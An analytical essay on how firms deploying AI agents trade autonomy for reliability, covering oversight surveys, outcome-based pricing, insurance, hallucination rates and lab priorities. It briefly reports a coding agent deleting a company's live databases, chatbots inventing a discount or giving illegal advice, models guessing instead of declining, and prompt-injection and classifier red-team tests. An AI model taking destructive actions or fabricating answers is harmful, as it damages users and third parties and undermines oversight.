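Unlike car buyers, who had to pick from the systems on sale, a company that deploys an AI agent can decide how much the agent may do before a person steps in. In 2025, most of the companies researchers studied gave very capable models small, well-defined jobs and kept people to check the results. They gave up much of what the models could do in order to make their agents more reliable, but few ended up with agents they could leave unsupervised.

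### Strong models on small tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed teams behind AI agents for 20 case studies and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, but the samples for individual questions are smaller because every question was optional.

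| Deployed agents in the survey | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Take fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| May take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 |
| Have people evaluate their output | 74% | 31 |

With only 31 answers, the last figure could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. It also doesn't measure supervision, because evaluation includes testing an agent during development. Pan and colleagues write that these agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 52% used another AI model as a judge.

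A step is a single action, such as a search. Limiting an agent's steps, like giving it shorter tasks, leaves fewer chances for an error to ruin the work.

Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". They mostly give up autonomy. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. But 17 of the 20 used closed-source models, and at least ten of those used models from Anthropic or OpenAI that were among the best at the time. Teams said the cost of running the models was negligible compared with that of the doctors and senior engineers whose time they saved. The organisations generally chose capable models, gave them simple tasks, and still checked their work.

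Some teams were exceptions and kept an older model running alongside its replacement, because a new model can break a system that developers have tuned to the old one. These teams gave up some of the newer model's capability in exchange for predictable behaviour.

Organisations' tolerance for slow responses is weaker evidence that they are giving something up. Interviewees said an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as giving the job to a colleague, so they lost almost nothing by waiting. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. These organisations could probably accept a much slower agent if it needed less checking, but they were not asked about that trade-off in the study. Teams building voice agents could not accept a much slower agent, because callers notice even a short pause.

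### Where people stand in the process

One case study is an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up what the patient's insurance covers, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It does each step by itself but can't change the order of the steps or the goal.

A second AI model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others. Pan and colleagues don't give the actual shares, but if the second model flagged 20% of cases and experts sampled 10% of the rest, they would read 28% of the agent's output. Pan and colleagues describe the agent as assisting nurses and say that people usually make the final decision in systems like this one, so a nurse may also look at the cases the experts don't review.

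Without the random sample, the team would learn about confident mistakes only when somebody lost money or a patient's approval was delayed. Experts may now read only a fraction of the output, but reaching that point took a lot of expert work, including months of collecting and labelling test cases because no public data existed.

Another agent diagnoses faults in live computer systems. It can read data but not change anything, so it writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Six of the 20 teams restricted their agents to reading. A mistake by such an agent does no harm unless a person acts on it, but the company gives up having the agent fix faults when no engineer is available.

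Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent updates code to work with a new version of Spark, a data-processing program. It makes and tests its changes in a copy of the real system, and the code goes into use only after passing automatic checks. The team fine-tuned an open model because a commercial one would have cost too much at that volume. The agent with the most freedom therefore had an easy and dependable way to catch errors, which most office work lacks, rather than the most powerful model.

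### Whether companies now allow more autonomy

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. People who attend these events are probably more enthusiastic about agents than the average manager, so typical companies may have set tighter limits. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

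The models are also much better now. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of December 2025 on 150 tasks at a simulated online retailer, and the best failed about 40%. Ritchie and colleagues take this as a sign that the ten-step limit reflected what agents could do, but Pan and colleagues think human involvement might last as a deliberate design choice. If Ritchie and colleagues are right, companies should have loosened their limits as models improved, but companies probably value control for its own sake, or face rules that require it, if the limits have hardly moved.

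Later surveys don't settle this, because their questions differ and most come from companies with something to sell. The sharpest change is in PYMNTS (2026), which reports that 98.3% of chief product officers at large companies refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025, but only 63.3% did in November. Such a large shift in three months probably reflects mood, or who answered, more than what agents were doing.

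Other figures suggest that supervision remains common. Dynatrace, a monitoring software company, found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. DIGIT reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, 13% of organisations used fully autonomous agents and 64% used a mix of autonomous and supervised ones. G2's *Bounded Autonomy* reports that the most common approach, used by 54% of organisations, was to review only exceptions, while sensitive work required human approval in 77% of cases. It seems plausible that companies in 2026 check only exceptions in routine work and approve each step where a mistake would be serious.

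Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) describes a survey by Caylent, a cloud consultancy, in which 98% of business leaders would let agents change live systems on their own under certain conditions. Those conditions could include waiting for a person's approval, so the agents would not necessarily be unsupervised. In the same survey, 83% rated stronger guardrails as at least as important as a more intelligent model for speeding up adoption. That figure includes people who rated the two equally, so it doesn't show that most would accept a less intelligent model to get stronger guardrails.

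### Companies that stopped checking everything

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 AI deployments that their owners considered successful. In 46% of them, a person worked with the AI or approved each output. In 34%, the AI did more than 80% of the work alone and people reviewed exceptions or final results. The remaining 20% ran from start to finish without human intervention. The study gives two different periods for its interviews, one ending in January 2025 and the other in February 2026, so it can't be used to tell whether autonomy has grown since Pan and colleagues' survey.

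The median productivity gain was 71% where people reviewed only exceptions and 30% where they approved everything. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since companies review exceptions mainly in high-volume work where they can undo mistakes. Their figures by type of work suggest that the choice of tasks matters a great deal:

| Type of work | Typical supervision | Average gain |
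|---|---|---|
| IT operations | Exceptions only | 90% |
| Customer support | Exceptions only | 71% |
| Claims processing | Exceptions only | 50% |
| Field service | Approval of every output | 80% |
| Clinical notes | Approval of every output | 66% |
| Coding | Continuous collaboration | 54% |

In these rows, average gains were slightly larger where people approved every output than where they reviewed only exceptions, so a company shouldn't expect its gains to double if it simply stops approving outputs.

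One of the companies, which runs a fleet of refrigerated trailers, had almost the same problem as the bookkeeper. It receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone, and seven people used to process them full time. An AI system now reads the invoices, matches them to templates and enters them in the company's accounts with 85% accuracy, and two people remain. When the developers offered to keep improving the system, the company's president said "80% is perfect for us". The president wanted to cut costs and clear the backlog immediately, and didn't care whether accuracy later reached 95%.

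This attitude is reasonable given the numbers. If 85% accuracy means that 15% of invoices need correcting, that is about 15,000 a year. Seven people used to process 100,000, or about 14,300 each, so two people could redo all 15,000 by hand in a little over half their time and spend the rest finding the errors. Raising accuracy to 95% might have cut one more job. The company chose an unreliable system with a small team of checkers instead of waiting for a reliable one, which suggests that reliability matters less to an organisation that can spread the checking over a large volume of work.

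A chain of about two dozen supermarkets went further and replaced its human buyer with an AI system that forecasts sales and decides what to order, when and from which supplier. Waste fell by 40% and products ran out 80% less often. Like the bookkeeper's slow agent, the system does one kind of job without anyone approving each decision. This suits ordering because a bad order costs little and shows up within days as empty shelves or spoiled food.

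Companies kept people involved where a single error could be very expensive or where the law required it. Doctors, for example, had to review every AI-written note, however good the notes were. Some large organisations also kept human review when full automation was technically possible, because they judged that the risk outweighed the savings. Even with a more reliable agent, they would still need to supervise it until a regulator or their own risk managers agreed that they could stop.

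### Paying only for completed work

Some companies that sell AI agents charge only for completed work. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each successful outcome from its agent, Fin, according to digidai (2026). Zendesk, a competitor, charges about $1.50 to $2 for each request its agents resolve, according to The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*.

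Paying only for successful work is appealing because it gives the seller a reason to prevent failures. The economic analysis in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that payment per token instead encourages an agent to be wordy, and that a flat subscription encourages its maker to save money by lowering quality.

Candace Marshall, a Zendesk vice president, writes in *Understanding outcome-based pricing* that this model shifts part of the performance risk to the seller. That part is small when mistakes are expensive. If the capable system in the worked example costs $10 per task, an uncaught failure costs the buyer $210 under a flat fee, including the wasted $10, and $200 under payment by result. The arrangement protects buyers well only when a failure costs little more than the fee, as when an unanswered question goes to a human agent.

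Somebody also has to notice when the AI fails. Intercom charges for Fin when the customer confirms that the problem is solved, when Fin completes a set procedure, or when the customer stops asking for help after Fin replies. A customer who believes a wrong answer, or gives up, can therefore count as a success. BCG, a consultancy, found that payment per completed job was among the least popular pricing models, mainly because buyers and sellers struggle to agree on what counts as completed. Intercom tested the idea of having a second AI confirm each result, but some buyers suspected it would just agree with the first.

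Payment by result can discourage an agent's maker from letting the agent decline to answer when it is unsure. The maker earns nothing if the agent passes a question to a person or gives a wrong answer that the customer reports. It earns the fee if the answer is right or if nobody notices that it is wrong. Apart from the computing cost and the risk of losing the customer, the maker therefore always does better if the agent answers. With a fee of $1 for each right answer and a penalty of $9 for each wrong one, the maker would profit from answering only when the agent was more than 90% likely to be right. For a threshold of 99%, the penalty would have to be $99.

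*Pricing AI agents* reports what buyers told Intercom they would pay for this kind of contract. None of them wanted to pay per conversation, and the most popular option was to pay per resolved problem. But if paying per resolved problem cost 20% more for the same product, they would choose to pay per conversation, and only a few said they might accept a premium of about 10%. Intercom has an interest in making its own pricing look popular, so the low premium is more believable than the stated preference, though Intercom does not say how many buyers it asked. The agent and its error rate were the same in both options, so the premium is only what buyers would pay for a fairer bill. They might pay much more for an agent that made fewer mistakes.

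### Guarantees and insurance

A refund of the fee leaves the buyer with most of the loss, but a few insurers now cover some of it. Munich Re's aiSure is like a warranty that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. The start-up Armilla arranged a policy through the Lloyd's market for companies sued over a chatbot's errors. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Armilla said its policy would have applied in that case if the chatbot had performed far worse than expected.

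Policies like these cover an agent that performs worse than promised, but they don't cover every mistake. If an agent's maker promises 99% accuracy and the agent achieves it, paying a supplier twice is one of the expected errors, and the bookkeeper may have to bear the loss.

From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized US businesses a newer, broader policy that covers incidents such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without required approval or producing inaccurate output (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy may pay for investigating the incident, correcting the output and settling claims, and may also replace money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. Whether that includes a duplicate payment the agent was allowed to make will presumably depend on the policy's wording.

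When the company using an agent buys the insurance, the insurer bears the loss rather than the agent's maker. The maker then has a reason to improve the agent only if insurers charge less to cover safer ones. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC, a start-up, plans to test agents against its own standard and base its insurance prices on the results. Catalini and colleagues suggest that sellers add a liability charge to their own prices, with a higher charge for tasks that are harder to check.

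Such charges could put a market price on reliability. In the worked example, the capable system fails on 10% of tasks and each uncaught failure loses $200, so insuring it to run unsupervised would cost at least $20 per task. Insuring the narrow system, which fails on 1% of the tasks it accepts, would cost at least $2 for each. A buyer could compare both figures with the $15 cost of having a person check. But insurers first need to know the failure rates. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating likely losses from records of how agents behave. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

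Sales of these insurance policies would be only indirect evidence that companies want unsupervised AI, because a company might buy one and still check everything its agent does. It would be stronger evidence if companies paid extra for an agent that was cheap to insure and then stopped reviewing its work.

Few companies have bought insurance specifically for AI risks so far, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing those risks (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Many of the others may be concerned about errors but assume that their existing policies cover them. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that insurers have been adding AI exclusions to several types of business insurance.

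It can also be unclear who is at fault. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live databases of PocketOS, a software company. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to show how hard it can be to tell which policy applies. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which the customer blames the agent's developer and the developer replies that the customer set the agent up wrongly. A company that doesn't know who would pay has good reason to keep someone checking the agent's work, even if it rarely makes a mistake.

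## What this demand implies for AI labs

People worry about unreliable AI, but most keep using the most capable systems and save effort by checking them less. An AI lab could conclude that customers care little about reliability, and focus almost entirely on peak capability. Or it could conclude that customers behave this way because nobody sells a system they can safely use unsupervised, and try to build one.

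A lab has at least four options. It can keep raising capability and expect reliability to follow, train its models to decline when they are unsure, sell narrow systems with strong guarantees, or replace human supervision with automated checks. It can combine these, but they compete for the same researchers and computing power.

### Raising capability and expecting reliability to follow

Labs have good reasons to put capability first. Buyers choose frontier models even for simple jobs, as most of the organisations in Pan and colleagues' case studies did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model "for your hardest projects". A more capable model also does better on easier work. If agents are equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, and keep improving at the recent pace, then in about two years the best ones would succeed 99% of the time at a task they now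 complete half the time. General capability gains also help every customer, whereas making an agent dependable at bookkeeping does little for lawyers.

So far, though, reliability has lagged behind. Rabanser and colleagues found that their overall reliability score rose only slightly in 24 months. They also used twelve measures to track separate aspects of reliability. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably, but consistency barely improved. The newest models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents coped well with technical faults such as failed connections, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

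This uneven progress suggests that reliability depends partly on what labs work on. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that labs deliberately trained for calibration and safety, though they can't confirm it because the labs keep their training methods private. If they are right, labs could probably improve consistency faster by aiming at it. But consistency may be harder to improve, in which case waiting for more capable models could take less effort.

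A new model can also be worse than its predecessor at something customers rely on. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, gained two points on the testing firm's general index but lost 14 on a question-answering test for coding agents, because it omitted key facts more often than the previous version.

### How often leading models guess

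The labs already differ widely in how they train their models to behave when unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model can answer each question or decline. In the current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, here 50.

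The table shows each model at its highest effort setting, which Google calls "high" and the others call "max".

| Model | Guessing rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | about 21% |
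| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | at least 66 | at most 20 | at most 23% |

The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its net score of 48. Only Claude Fable 5.2 gets more questions right than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's accuracy must be at least 66%, which Opus 5.5 reaches at its second-highest setting. The last two columns are calculated from the others and leave out partly right answers.

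The last column matters most to someone who doesn't want to check the answers. About one in five of Opus 5.5's answers was wrong, compared with one in 25 of Argon's. A user who switched from Opus 5.5 to Argon would lose about 17 right answers per 100 questions and avoid about 15 wrong ones.

Whether that exchange is a good one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the worked example, an uncaught wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Without supervision, Carbon's responses to 100 questions are then worth as much as 49 right answers, Argon's as much as 44 and Opus 5.5's as much as 31. Carbon does better than Opus 5.5 whenever the ratio of harm to good is above about 0.6. Argon does better than Carbon only if the ratio reaches about four, so for most purposes Argon declines to answer too often.

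Google seems to have accepted lower accuracy to get Argon's low guessing rate. On the earlier version of the test, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly, five points less than Google's previous large model and 13 less than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Some of the lost points may be lucky guesses that Argon no longer makes. But a lab can reduce guessing without lowering accuracy, as OpenAI did when it cut its rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

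GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the general index, but it was more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. On the current version, it guessed instead of declining 59% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra. It may not give many more wrong answers in total, because it also answers more questions correctly.

The test is a limited guide to unsupervised work because it measures recall of difficult facts, while the bookkeeper's agent would mostly read numbers from documents it already has.

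### Whether customers follow the guessing rates

Sales figures can't yet show whether customers prefer models that guess less. Paying users got access to Argon only in mid-October, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), and when Google announced Carbon two weeks later, only selected users could try it. Later figures will also be hard to interpret, because the companies' apps, speeds and prices affect customers' choices too.

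Google does not seem to charge extra for models that guess less often. Even before a 50% launch discount, Carbon and Argon cost half as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. But they use many tokens, so Carbon costs about $7.76 per task on the general index, compared with $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra and $10.04 for Opus 5.5. The discount may reflect Google's need to win back customers more than what those customers would pay for reliability.

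Users' comments are mixed. One person quoted by Huxiu thought Carbon was so much better than Argon that Google should have skipped Argon, although Carbon guesses more often. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company needed to do more to make its models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritise it. Neither set of comments is representative, and the complaints about Astra concern its judgement more than its factual errors.

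Carbon may eventually offer a better test. Developers told Huxiu that it writes two to four times more slowly and takes just over twice as long on finance and tax tasks. A slow model that makes few mistakes is similar to the bookkeeper's slow agent, although Google doesn't tell customers they can leave Carbon's work unchecked.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that labs train models to guess because common tests reward it. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and would have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly:

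| | Declines the other 40 | Guesses the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Score with no penalty for wrong answers | 60 | 70 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | 60 | −200 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can only help a model's score, just as it can only help a student on a multiple-choice exam. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer with errors.

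Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main tests and stating them in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. In the worked example, where a failure loses twice as much as a success gains, the threshold is two-thirds. They doubt that separate tests of guessing will change much, because a model that declines to answer would still score lower on all the other tests.

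Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra guesses most often among the models in the table above. Knowing the cause of guessing evidently wasn't enough to remove it. But some incentives have changed. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' general index, and Carbon ranked first on both the test and the index when it was announced.

### Whether users would accept more refusals

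Changing the tests would achieve less if customers themselves prefer an AI that always answers. Argon declined or only partly answered about half the questions in an unusually hard set, but someone who heard "I don't know" that often in daily use might well switch to another product. In the *PRISM* data, people asked for AI that admits uncertainty, yet gave lower scores to answers that sounded like refusals.

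An unreliable attempt can also be useful when checking is easy. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes this point about programming, where a developer can run the code and discard it if it fails. A lab that trained its coding agent to decline whenever it was less than 90% sure would deprive its customers of many attempts they wanted.

These objections are weaker if users can set the threshold. The bookkeeper could tell the agent to make ledger entries only when it is 99% sure, but accept its best guess about which supplier sent an unlabelled invoice. A model could also give its guess and label it as one. Either way, people who want quick ideas wouldn't have to accept the refusals that suit people who want to leave an agent unsupervised.

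A harder problem is that the model has to predict which tasks it will fail. The capable system in the worked example succeeds on 90% of tasks. To accept 80% of tasks and succeed on 99% of those, it would have to decline 92% of the tasks it would have failed and only 12% of those it would have got right.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability, which they call discrimination, by how often an agent is more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Better calibration doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet users can't use its confidence to choose which results to check. For now, declining when unsure looks like a more promising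 route to unsupervised AI in structured work than in open-ended research.

### Selling narrow systems with guarantees

Even if buyers can't test AI systems themselves, they can learn something about reliability from which makers are willing to offer a guarantee, which they can't learn from an advertised success rate. In the worked example, covering the loss from every failure costs ten times as much per task for the capable system as for the narrow one, so the maker of the less reliable system would lose money if it matched a rival's guarantee at the same price.

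Demand for narrow systems is limited. The users in the worked example would give up between 20% and 39% of tasks, and Mercedes and BMW found few buyers for cars that could drive unsupervised only in slow motorway traffic. But work on peak capability can also improve narrow products, because companies already get dependable results by giving very capable models small jobs.

Some professional fields look suitable for guaranteed AI work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, with the top 15 models sometimes only three percentage points apart. At those scores, no company could afford to guarantee all the work in a field. But when rival models are this similar in capability, a company that could guarantee even the routine work would stand out. The report also finds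 that competition is shifting from capability towards cost, reliability and usefulness.

Labs may not be the best sellers of such guarantees. A bookkeeping software company knows better than a lab what its customers' records look like and which tasks to exclude. A lab would also risk many claims at once, because one faulty update could cause the same mistake for every customer. Labs might do better to sell a consistent model to specialist companies, keep old versions available, and let those companies guarantee the finished product.

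### Replacing supervision with automated checks

Automated checks fit people's behaviour best, because they let users keep the capable system and do less work. When Anthropic made such a check the default in Claude Code, it built on an existing habit of many users, and the check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it submit about 25% more code changes for review, though the most productive developers may have been the most eager to use it.

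Tests by outside companies suggest that an automated check adds some safety, but that the underlying model can matter more. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read, such as web pages. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but even without an automated check, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models. OpenAI's version of the check made a much bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

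In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of examples it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Both tests concern deliberate attacks and provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes.

With a check like this, the bookkeeper would still have to find wrongly matched invoices. For a lab, building a check that also finds those is close to building a more reliable model, except that the check only has to recognise a mistake. This is easiest when the answer has to satisfy a rule, such as that two totals must agree.

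### When a small gain in reliability matters most

The best argument for putting reliability first is that a small improvement near 100% can remove the need for supervision. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate can be enough when people check the work, but not when the system runs alone and nobody can tell which tasks it will get wrong.

In the worked example, with a supervisor who catches 80% of failures, supervision stops being worthwhile once the agent succeeds on about 93.3% of tasks. Each extra percentage point of reliability is worth $3 per task above that rate but 76 cents below it, where the supervisor would catch most of the failures anyway. Improving the agent from 90% to 93% adds about $2.30 per task, while improving it from 94% to 97% adds $9.

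The effect is much larger for someone with more tasks than they can supervise. Suppose a user has 500 tasks a day, can supervise 32 of them, and loses $900 from each uncaught failure. At 89% reliability, an unsupervised task loses money on average, so the user does only the 32 supervised tasks and gains about $1,960 a day. At 92%, each of the other 468 tasks is worth $20 on average unsupervised, and the user's daily gain rises to about $11,500, almost six times as much.

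Rules can make the threshold even sharper. If a company requires supervision until an agent reaches 99%, going from 98.9% to 99% is worth about $13 per task, and a lab gets little reward for coming close. But some rules have no threshold, such as those that require doctors to read every AI-written note.

People who have already stopped supervising don't have a threshold either. Each percentage point of reliability is worth $3 to them from the start, about four times as much as to someone who supervises. If many users now don't supervise their agents, as Claude Code's records suggest, labs should value reliability more than they would if everyone checked carefully.

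This suggests that labs should divide their effort by type of work. Greater capability is probably worth more in work such as research or difficult programming, where models still fail often and people will check the results anyway. In routine, high-volume work where models already succeed about nine times in ten, labs should put more effort into making models consistent, getting them to decline tasks they are likely to get wrong, and automating checks. They could start with tasks where one mistake is serious enough that people still supervise.

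### Mistakes that other people pay for

Demand is a poor guide when the user bears only part of the loss from a failure. Suppose an uncaught failure loses $200, of which $50 falls on the user and $150 on others, such as suppliers who get paid late. To the user, the capable system is worth $85 per task unsupervised and $80.40 supervised, so the user stops supervising it. When everyone's losses are counted, the system is worth $70 per task unsupervised and $77.40 supervised. Going without supervision therefore gains the user $4.60 per task but leaves everyone, taken together, $7.40 worse off.

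This user would also give up only about 14% of tasks to get the reliable narrow system, compared with 20% for someone who bore the whole loss. So a lab that followed its customers' preferences would invest too little in reliability, even if it measured those preferences perfectly.

Some of the failures that Rabanser and colleagues list could have harmed people who never used the AI. For example, a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and a business that followed it might have harmed others. In aviation, where mistakes can kill people who had no part in choosing the equipment, US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, rather than letting what passengers would pay determine the standard.

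### Liability and published reliability figures

Buyers may also underinvest in reliability because they can't see it before they pay. By the rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*, a user needs to check about 300 tasks without finding a failure to be confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. At 15 minutes per check, that takes 75 hours. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so most buyers who tried it would wrongly suspect the agent of being worse. If customers can't tell a 99% reliable agent from a 95% reliable one, they won't pay much more for the more reliable one, and a lab has little reason to build it.

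An independent tester could run thousands of tasks once and share the results with every buyer. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to publish reliability profiles alongside accuracy, and suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before giving an agent live work. For the bookkeeper, a useful profile would give the share of invoices the agent refuses, the error rate on those it accepts, and how often it gives the same result for the same invoice. The profile needs more than a guessing rate, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

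Labs could train their models to do well on the published tests without making them more reliable elsewhere. Keeping some questions private helps detect this. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that labs had trained on the public ones. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use good scores to justify removing human oversight too soon.

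Published figures would help buyers, but it would take something like liability to make them care about losses that fall on others. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot invented. Rulings like this give companies that use AI a reason to supervise it or pay for a more reliable system. They affect the lab that built the model only if customers demand better terms or buy elsewhere.

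Making labs liable for their models' mistakes would affect them directly, but could make the models decline to answer too often. A lab that earned $1 per answer and paid $200 for each uncaught mistake would want its model to answer only when it was at least 99.5% likely to be right, because withholding a useful answer would lose the lab only $1. The user in the worked example would want an answer at 67%. Users would also have less reason to check answers. A lab could reduce these problems by selling the same model at a low price to people who accept the risk and at a higher price to people who want their losses covered. Users could then choose the cheaper terms for brainstorming and the insured terms for paying suppliers, but the law would have to ensure that suppliers didn't bear the losses from mistakes made under the cheaper terms.
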